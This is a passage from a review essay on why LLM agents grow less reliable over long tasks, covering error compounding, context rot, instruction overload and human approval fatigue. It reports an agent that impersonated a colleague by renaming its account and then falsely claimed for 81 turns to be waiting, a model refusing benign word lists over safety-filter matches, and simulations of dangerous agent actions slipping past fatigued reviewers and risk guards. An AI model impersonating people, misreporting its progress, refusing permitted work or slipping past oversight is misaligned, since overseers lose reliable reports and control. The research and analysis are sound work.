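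Experiments that repeat the same operation avoid most of these problems, because the last operation is no harder in itself than the first. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and analysed 10,664 runs. In three of the kinds, the model had to keep account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by making tool calls, each of which revealed only the next link.

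Seven of the nine models always completed chains of two links, but at 16 links no model succeeded more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 87% on eight-link chains to 13% on 16-link ones. With a constant chance of failure per link, as r^H assumes, it would have fallen only to 76%. However, each figure seems to come from only about 15 attempts, and the results are noisy enough that Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 links than on four. Across all the tasks, the simple r^H curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

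Mittal also found that, in the longer runs, models got an average of 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. The decline doesn't establish that, because a hazard rate concerns only runs that have not yet gone wrong, and these averages include runs that have. If a model gets an account balance wrong at step five, its later balances will also be wrong, even if it does every later sum correctly. An agent with a constant 5% chance of a first error at each step, and no ability to recover, would be right in 60% of runs after 10 steps and in 36% after 20. Its accuracy would fall throughout the run without its hazard rate changing. Mittal reports that the models rarely recovered from an error, so some of the decline must come from earlier errors carrying forward.

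The study has other limits. Mittal is its only author, the tasks are synthetic, and most of the models are old or small, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Success fell as the number of steps grew, even when Mittal shortened the context, which suggests that a full context is not the only cause.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against a constant error rate. The researchers had leading models of the time repeat an operation N times, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule, and counted a sequence as correct only if all of it was right. A single error was enough to fail a sequence, so any further errors it caused couldn't lower the score. Accuracy still fell faster than r^N, the decline expected if each step had the same independent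 chance r of being correct, and it collapsed around a characteristic length. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent errors for every model and task they studied.

In these experiments, models were therefore less reliable per operation on long sequences than on short ones. Splitting a long sequence into shorter ones should help, whether the models got worse as they went along or were worse from the start because the sequence was longer. But the models were writing out long answers rather than using tools and reading the results, so they didn't get the corrections that an agent gets from its environment.

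Rahman and colleagues had human annotators mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs by tool-using agents on software, computer-use and science tasks. After that mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The researchers conclude that late errors are largely inherited from earlier ones. Some may come from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. The 11-to-14-fold ratio probably exaggerates how much one error causes another, because wrong steps also cluster in runs where the task was too hard from the start.

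Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and the feedback they received, rather than on the software running them. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them plenty of information about what had gone wrong. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice a mistake but stay stuck.

The errors that ruin a run also seem to start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between a fault and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Stopping such a run halfway through would usually be too late to prevent the error,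 and its result might not be visible yet. The researchers used Claude to annotate the runs, and their sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how common early faults are in general.

One of their examples shows how failure can also make a run longer. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A company's logs would show a long run that failed, but the failure is what made the run long. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. So if an operator found that runs of more than 50 steps usually fail, that would be no reason to think a 50-step cap would make them succeed, although it might save the cost of waiting.

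One way to avoid this problem is to measure the length of the task instead of the length of the run. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which tested eight models on 120 tasks, took each task's length from a reference solution. Longer tasks still had lower success rates than others in the same family, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove length was the cause.

### Longer tasks for current models

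*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two of the strongest current models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models had to write programs that build chain-reaction machines with 4 to 13 stages in the 3D software Blender. For example, a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over a row of dominoes and tip a seesaw. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, watched each machine and scored each stage from 0 to 10 on how well it worked and set off the next.

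Average scores fell steadily as the number of stages rose. Claude Fable 5.1, working as an agent in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra, writing the program in a single response, each scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage machines as on the shortest ones. Since the score is an average over stages, extra stages alone wouldn't lower it. But if a domino falls the wrong way at the third stage, nothing sets off the fourth, and every later stage loses points. The errors therefore compound inside the machine, and the results don't show whether the agent made them early or late in its run.

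GPT-6 Astra's scores declined least when it worked as an agent in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. In that setup it averaged 5.25 across all the multi-stage machines, compared with 2.47 for a single response, even after the researchers repaired the errors that stopped some of the programs from running. A coding agent can run its program, check the result and revise the code, so in this case more steps went with better work. However, the comparison may favor Codex CLI, because Peng and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI to assemble the reference versions of these machines.

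## What builds up in an agent's context during a run

By its hundredth step, an agent is working from far more text than at its first, and some of that text records its own mistakes and failed attempts. Developers often call the decline in performance that follows "context rot". The term covers several possible causes, which need different remedies. Any shorter context should help if length alone is the cause, but if old errors are the cause, removing only those would be enough. Researchers can test these causes separately because they can edit a model's context while keeping the next task the same.

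### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. To check whether models could still find the facts, they separately asked two small open models to recite the facts and the question word for word. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B (8B means 8 billion parameters, or weights), did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems lengthened to 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the same problems was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Across models and tasks, the paper reports declines of 13.9% to 85% despite perfect retrieval, although the researchers didn't run the recitation test on the three commercial models.

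Essays can distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank spaces as filler. Finally, they hid the filler from the model, so it could use only the words of the short version. The numbers marking each token's position still had a gap of up to 30,000 between the facts and the question. With the largest gap, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task.

The commercial models, which the researchers tested with blank spaces, mostly lost less accuracy. GPT-4o added up variables perfectly at every length but lost 7 points on school maths problems at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on the same problems. A Claude model lost up to 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions. All five models are now old, and the Claude results need some caution because the paper gives identical figures for Claude on two other tasks, which looks like a copying error.

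In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026), Liu attributes models' errors to the content of the added text rather than its length. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text and asked small open models for the code. When the other text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the other text was more sentences about secret codes, its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%.

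Almost all the damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a rival, and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Liu explains this by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The share of attention that goes to the relevant sentence is

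a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j))

where s is the model's score for that sentence and the s_j are its scores for everything else. Suppose the relevant sentence contributes 100 to the sum. A thousand irrelevant tokens that contribute 0.01 each add only 10, so the sentence keeps 91% of the attention. Two rivals that contribute 100 each cut its share to a third. In Liu's shorter contexts, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while length explained at most 8%.

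Part of the effect comes from the task itself, however. If a text gives two codes for the river and doesn't mark either as current, even a perfect reader can only guess. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much rival codes would hurt a model that had some way of choosing between them. The result for neutral text doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that thousands of extra tokens can be harmless when a model only has to look something up.

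Liu also questions the hidden-filler test. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the random numbers from the model lowered its accuracy by 46 points, although the same numbers did not lower it when they were visible. Models aren't trained on inputs with such gaps in position, so the gap itself may cause the drop. That weakens the most direct evidence that length alone does harm, but doesn't disprove it. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

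Agents' contexts hold many competing versions of the same information. In the online-shop example, the context holds the checkout file before and after the edit, and a test report with two failures followed by one with none. These appear in order, so an agent can in principle work out which is current. But a run that edits one file 30 times leaves up to 30 outdated versions in the context, while a run of the same length that reads 30 different files leaves none. A cap on steps or tokens would treat these two runs alike, although, if Liu is right, only the first would benefit much from a clean-up.

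### The agent's own errors

An agent's context also contains its earlier output, including its mistakes. Mistakes clustered in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, but hard tasks may explain part of the clustering. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting the errors themselves.

Their task needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong. So an old mistake can't lower the score just by carrying forward, as it can in Mittal's averages.

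All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on single turns also fell over the run, although every turn required the same kind of sum.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on their first turn, which suggests that the length of the history itself lowers accuracy. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did, which is the clearest demonstration of self-conditioning. Task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the researchers set the error rate themselves.

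Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of a model's training rewards predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at matching the pattern, whether it is correct or wrong.

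Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. Qwen3 models in this mode were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. One possible reason is that training for thinking mode rewards correct results more than plausible continuations. Another is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each new turn more independently. Asking a model to check its earlier total was much less effective. It helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

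For models without thinking mode, showing only the most recent turns also helped. The fewer past turns Gemma3-12B was shown, the longer it kept going, because there were fewer old errors to imitate. Past turns are unusually easy to drop in this task because it uses a running total, so the model needs only the dictionary, its latest total and the new word.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to working agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one example, an agent kept rewording a query and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also get stuck like this because it lacks a better idea, and nobody added or removed errors in these runs to test which explanation was right. Many current agents also use some form of thinking mode, which may keep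 them from imitating their old answers but doesn't correct an error they have already saved to a file.

### Giving up on a search

Agents that search the web can fail by stopping too soon. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (June 2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues gave four large open models difficult research questions from three benchmarks. The models' context windows held 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and each run could last up to 100 turns. Another model classified how each run ended: a confident answer, an uncertain answer, an admission of failure or no answer. Its labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of 300 cases.

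In short runs, wrong answers tended to be confident. As runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they admitted they couldn't verify, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three benchmarks for these models, 58% of the runs by GLM-4.7 and 53% of those by Qwen3.5 ended in one of these two ways. (Context anxiety, developers' name for finishing early when an agent believes that its context is nearly full, is a separate idea, because it concerns the space that remains.)

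Hard questions produce both long runs and failures, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a long context makes a model give up. Xia and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it does. They ran each question five times and found many of these endings among the failed runs, even on questions the same model usually got right. They also had a model mark each step as a struggle if it repeated a failed attempt or made no progress. Runs were generally more likely to end this way if they had a larger share of struggling steps than other runs of similar length, or if they were longer than other runs with a similar share. Neither comparison fully removes the effect of difficulty, since a model may struggle more on attempts that started badly.

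Changing the context is a better test. The researchers first left the context unchanged and told models to continue, up to twice per run, which lowered GLM-4.7's rate only from 58.2% to 57.8%. They then tried seven ways of shortening the context during a run. The table below compares four setups for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp.

| | Correct | Gave up, or uncertain and wrong | No answer | Tool calls per run |
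|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 27.7 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |
| Only the last three turns' tool results kept | 42.0% | 39.0% | 5.8% | 50.3 |
| Subtasks given to separate agents | 44.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% | 65.8 |

With summaries, the model almost stopped giving up, and it found 15 more correct answers per 100 runs. But the share of runs that ended without an answer rose by almost 42 percentage points. Only about a quarter of the runs in which the model would have given up produced correct answers instead, and most of the rest never finished. The model also made more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the improvement comes from doing more work. Xia and colleagues also describe these methods as a way of using more computation on a question.

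The choice of threshold involves the same trade-off. When Qwen3.5 summarised at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, the share of runs in which it gave up or answered uncertainly and wrongly rose from 2.4% to 20.2%, but the share left unfinished fell from 38% to 16%. Accuracy was 45.0% and 46.6%, a smaller difference than the variation between repetitions. The best method also depended on the model. Passing subtasks to separate agents worked best for Qwen3.5, raising its average accuracy over the three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%, but it was the least effective of the seven methods for GLM-4.7.

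When an agent has found nothing, admitting it is more useful than guessing confidently. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times and discarded the runs that ended with the agent giving up or expressing doubt. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on how they chose a final answer from the remaining runs. Unlike the sleep-deprived volunteers who failed to notice their decline, these models often gave a usable warning at the end of a bad run.

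The study covers only open models, because companies usually hide the reasoning of their commercial ones. It is also limited to search tasks. A coding agent may not give up in the same way, because it can run tests to check its progress.

### When old context is still needed

So far, shorter contexts have mostly helped, but Mittal found the opposite in the three artificial tasks that supply one operation after another. The model received the same operations over the same number of turns in two versions, one with its full history and one with only recent history and a carried-over record of the current state. Success fell faster with the shortened context, with a slope of −0.69 per doubling of the number of steps, compared with −0.44 for the full history.

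These slopes are in log-odds, the scale METR uses for its success curve. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.44), or about 0.64, with the full history, and halves them with the shortened context. If both versions started at 90% for two steps, the model would succeed about 61% of the time at 32 steps with the full history and about 36% with the shortened context.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. A third version, which delivered all the operations in a single prompt, partly supports this. Its slope was −0.40, statistically indistinguishable from the full history's, so spreading the work over many turns doesn't seem to cause the decline. But the comparison can't rule out length as a problem in general. These tasks had at most 32 short operations, so shortening the context removed little clutter, whereas Xia's agents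 had tens of thousands of tokens of clutter.

The tasks also differ in what a later step needs. In Sinha's sum, the only part of the history it needs is the latest total. Mittal's model had to maintain several account balances, or apply string edits in order, where one bad edit makes every later result wrong. If the carried-over record is wrong, the model may be able to work out the right value, but only if the earlier operations are still in its context.

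The effect of removing context also depends on which part is removed. Mittal's explanation is that pruning removes the earlier reasoning the agent was building on. One of Xia's methods discarded old tool results, such as the contents of web pages, but kept the agent's earlier reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that uses a fixed collection of documents, this raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%. An agent may have little use for a page it read 40 steps ago if it still has the conclusion it drew from that page.

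*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how one run can contain both kinds of work. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The count depends only on the previous answer, while spotting a duplicate may depend on a record from 300 steps earlier.

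The model never lost count in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Mistakes in its sums and copied codes rose little or not at all. But its hazard rate for errors about duplicates rose from 0.19% a step in the first 200 steps to about 1.1% a step after that.

This resembles Mackworth's test of his observers, since the same small task comes up early and late. The results suggest that the model had more to remember, not that it had become worse at remembering. When a code repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The other late errors came from repeats over longer distances and from false alarms, where the model reported a new code as an old one. There was one false alarm in the first half and 39 in the second, when there were many more old codes to confuse with a new one. A window that showed only the last 20 steps would remove most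 of that confusion, but would also make a repeat after 150 steps impossible to recognise.

Adding text could do as much damage as removing it. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although its context was only about 14% longer at step 100. Listing the codes it had already seen reduced errors about duplicates but made it lose count in every run. Repeating the rules before each record also backfired, with all eight runs making an error about duplicates within the first 25 steps.

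Serval also changed one of the model's answers so that the count was 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When a short, exact reminder of the correct count came before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps every time. In another experiment with irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs contained a counting error without this reminder and none did with it. However, the correct count came from outside the model. A program can supply a count or a list of failing tests in this way, but it can't so easily supply an agent's reasons for rejecting a design three hours earlier. These results come from one small model on one artificial task.

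An agent's old context is mostly a burden when newer text has replaced it or when it records attempts that led nowhere, but it is needed when a later step depends on something that appears nowhere else. Removing it is safest if someone can first write down the current state briefly and exactly. The length of the run is a poor guide to whether that is possible, because the results of a 2,000-step search for one fact may fit in a paragraph when those of a 50-step program redesign do not.

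### Is it fatigue?

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, do use the word. They measure fatigue while a model is writing, from three signals inside it. One is how much attention the model still pays to the original prompt. Another is how far its internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt. The last is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Very low entropy often goes with repetition, and very high entropy with indecision. The researchers convert each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1 and combine them into a Fatigue Index:

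FI = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

The study covered nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but most of the analysis used a single small one, OPT-2.7B. The index tracked repetition well. Across three sets of questions, its rank correlation with the share of repeated text was between 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over the first 20 tokens alone, the correlation was only about 0.4, so the index is better at detecting repetition than at predicting it.

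Repetition itself lowers entropy, though, so the index partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the index, but on its own it did worse than chance at identifying the most repetitive texts. The researchers chose the weights in advance. They gave attention the most weight because they consider it the measure closest to whether a model follows its instructions, but this test didn't measure instruction-following.

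The paper is weak evidence of fatigue in agents. No output was longer than 120 tokens, a small fraction of the 2,000 tokens that one step added in the bug-fixing example. The index also rose sharply within the first five tokens and then levelled off. Some of that rise would happen even in a good answer, since attention has to cover more text as the answer grows and the model's internal state changes as it moves on to new words. Marwah and colleagues didn't test whether a model does the same job worse later on, or whether anything restores its performance.

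Mackworth's observers got worse at an unchanged task and did better after a break, which is a reasonable standard for calling something "fatigue". Sinha's models come closer to meeting it than Marwah's, because their accuracy fell on an equally easy sum and improved when they were given less of their history. Even there, "fatigue" is a poor description, because the problem is in the text that the model receives. Marwah and colleagues call the term an intentional analogy and warn against taking it literally. They also acknowledge that the index doesn't detect factual errors, and that a low score doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

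*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a more alarming figure. When teams of agents drift from their original behaviour, their success rate falls by 42%, from 87.3% of tasks to 50.6%. The figure comes from a simulation of 847 business workflows, which used assumed behaviour for GPT-4 and two Claude models rather than measurements of agents at work. It compares simulated teams that scored badly on a stability index with teams that scored well, not the same team early and late. The index includes errors and how often people had to step in, so a gap in success between those groups would be unsurprising even in real data. The paper calls the result a projection, and it can't show how quickly a real agent's work declines, or whether it declines at all.

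## Too much work at once: the agent, the servers and the reviewers

An agent can have too much to do at its first step, before its context contains any old errors or outdated files. Its operator may have given it 80 rules to follow or 1,000 customer reviews to sort. Thousands of other agents may be using the same servers, and one person may have to approve every action the agent proposes. These are all heavy loads, but only the rules and the reviews change the text the model works from.

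### Many instructions in one prompt

The best-known test of instruction overload is IFScale. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. With all 500, the best model included only 68% of them. According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost accuracy fastest at the start. Most errors with long lists were omissions, and the models neglected the end of the list most when it had 150 to 200 words.

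Those scores are out of date. In 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the test with newer models, which included all 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words when the list had 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

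The newer models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and said, reasonably, that a full report with 4,000 compulsory words was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused because the lists happened to combine words that its safety filter treated as dangerous. The results come from a company blog and a small number of runs, but the improvement is too large for those limitations to explain.

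An instruction to include a word is unusually easy to follow, because the model can put the word almost anywhere. Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules for a short text and checked each rule with a program, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. A prompt might ask for exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e". GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven or more rules it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

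Averaged over all the models, the chance of keeping any particular rule when there were k of them was about

p(k) = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight rules, this gives 41%, but the models kept all eight only 5.7% of the time. So a longer list gives the model more rules to break and also makes each rule less likely to be kept. For a given number of rules, breaking one made a model only slightly more likely to break another, so the failures multiply much as they do over the steps of a task. (If every model had kept each rule 41% of the time, all eight would have held in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. The real figure is probably higher because a few strong models do far better than average.) Letting a model correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the threshold by only one or two rules.

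*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) shows that a model can follow a rule far less often when the prompt contains other rules. When a limit on line length was the only style rule for a piece of Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97% of the time. With five other style rules in the prompt, those rates fell to 20% and 2%. Both models are old, but the rule's difficulty can't explain the drop, because the rule was the same in each case.

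In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Eliav (2026) tested five models on longer lists of rules. Each model had to write a short essay with a set number of paragraphs, an exact closing sentence and many required or forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, all five models were at or near zero, however Eliav formatted the list. If the rules were equally hard and independent, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 kept each rule fell from 99.4% with 10 rules to 96.5% with 40. This decline is more striking because the added rules were easier on average than the first five, although fitting more required words into a short essay may also be harder.

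Arize's 99% and Eliav's zero are compatible because Arize measured the share of instructions that a model followed, while Eliav measured the share of answers that followed every instruction. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them. Those omissions hardly matter in a business report, but if an agent breaks one of its 80 rules, it may be the rule against changing the customer database.

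The instructions given to real agents are harder still to follow. Kutomanov reports that the best model on AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the prompts of working agents, fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests models on rules that accumulate over a conversation, found that models satisfied 37.5% of individual constraints on average, and that only two Gemini models satisfied more than half.

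Giving an agent each rule only where it applies may help. *LIFT* (2026) attached rules to particular sections of a document. When the number of rules per section was fixed, rules elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on frontier models, but smaller models continued to get worse. An operator could therefore add the rules for database changes to the prompt only when the agent is about to make one. Repeating the rules is less dependable. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, repeating all of them at the end of a long dialogue raised compliance by 22 percentage points, but Serval's small model did worse when the rules came before every record.

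### Many items in one prompt

An agent may also have to apply one simple instruction to many items. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models up to 2,000 items in a single prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time. Accuracy declined slightly up to somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then collapsed. At 2,000 items, every model was right less than 20% of the time. The number of items affected accuracy more than the length of the context did.

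The collapse happens partly because the total has to be exactly right. A model that judged 99.9% of reviews correctly would get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time, though its total could still be right if opposite errors cancelled out. Chen and colleagues also limited each answer to 20,000 tokens. For 2,000 items, that leaves ten tokens per item, too few to reason about each one at any length. At that size, nearly 30% of answers were too badly formatted for the researchers' program to read.

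*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) scored each problem separately, so errors on different problems could not combine in this way. When DeepSeek-R1 had to answer 3 to 12 easy school maths problems in one prompt, its accuracy stayed at 96%. With two to five problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, its accuracy fell from 82% to 52%. A larger output limit made almost no difference. The researchers blame "overthinking", in which a model writes far more reasoning than a problem needs. Their evidence is that models trained to reason briefly kept more of their accuracy.

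Grouping can occasionally help for the same reason. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that putting several independent questions together can discourage overthinking, but that very large or mixed groups may make the answers less coherent.

When the items are independent, the obvious remedy is to give each item or small group its own context and have an ordinary program add up the results, though this requires more calls to the servers.

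### What a busy server does to an agent

A server that runs a language model usually processes many users' requests at once. Moving the model's weights through the chip is often the slow part of producing a token, and a batch of requests can share that work. Each request keeps its own context, so one customer's 80 rules do not end up in another customer's prompt.

The size of the batch can still change an answer slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that server software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request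 can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy and when it is quiet.

To measure the effect, the lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using the setting that always picks the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

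Both birthplaces are correct, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a busy server produces worse answers. But one different token can lead an agent to open a different file, and two runs of the same task may then have little in common. An operator who sees an agent fail at 3 p.m. and succeed at 3 a.m. could easily mistake this variation for tiredness. Finding out whether load lowers quality would require running the same tasks many times at busy and quiet hours and comparing the success rates.

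A company could also deliberately reduce quality when demand is high, for example by switching to a cheaper model. In a September 2025 postmortem on complaints that Claude's answers had got worse, Anthropic said it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed three bugs. One bug sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, and a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse. The denial is Anthropic's own account, but the bug shows that managing load can reduce quality by accident.

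The usual effects of a busy service are delays, timeouts and refused requests. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and the server handles one at a time, the average time per request is

W = s / (1 − u)

Here, s is the time a request takes on an idle server and u is the share of the time that the server is busy. If s is 2 seconds, a request takes 4 seconds on average when the server is busy half the time and 20 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. The same 500-step run would spend about 33 minutes on model calls in the first case and 2.8 hours in the second. Real servers handle requests in batches, so the exact numbers differ, but their waiting times also rise steeply near capacity. A cap on clock time would count all that waiting as part of the agent's working time.

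Timeouts can cause mistakes. If an agent issues a refund and the confirmation never arrives, a harness that retries the request may issue a second refund. Each retry also adds a request to a service that is already overloaded. If the harness writes every error message into the context, the agent has to work with a record of failures that neither the model nor the task caused.

### Approval requests and tired reviewers

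Many operators have their agents ask a person for approval before a risky action, such as deleting a folder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this often fails because there are too many requests. After approving many routine ones, people stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". To judge a request properly, a reviewer needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the action might affect, and agents produce this information faster than people can read it.

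Overloaded reviewers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted a coding agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The paper is a review and an argument rather than an experiment, but the problem it describes resembles the one Mackworth studied, in which people watched for a rare event among many ordinary ones.

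Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how requests for approval could make an agent less safe. A program called a guard scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would have a 90% chance of catching a dangerous action in the 30th request. If 30 more harmless requests came before it, it would be 60th and the chance would be 30%.

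Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by coding agents, scored for risk by fixed rules and a Claude model. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the guard sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer under the best policy, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through, either because the guard didn't send them or because the reviewer approved them. When the guard sent everything, 57% got through. With a capacity of 50, 22% got through under the best policy and 39% when the guard sent everything. So for a guard that sent everything, doubling the reviewer's capacity helped slightly more than switching to the best policy.

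This simulation had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The mix of actions was also unusual, since two-thirds were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. In everyday use, most requests would probably be harmless, so a good guard could filter out many more of them, but a reviewer might also become less alert. The simulated guard was not good, because to avoid missing any dangerous action it had to ask about almost every safe one as well.

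Even a well-rested reviewer may not know which actions are too risky to allow. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but if they disagree at all about what is risky, adding more of them won't settle which requests to stop.

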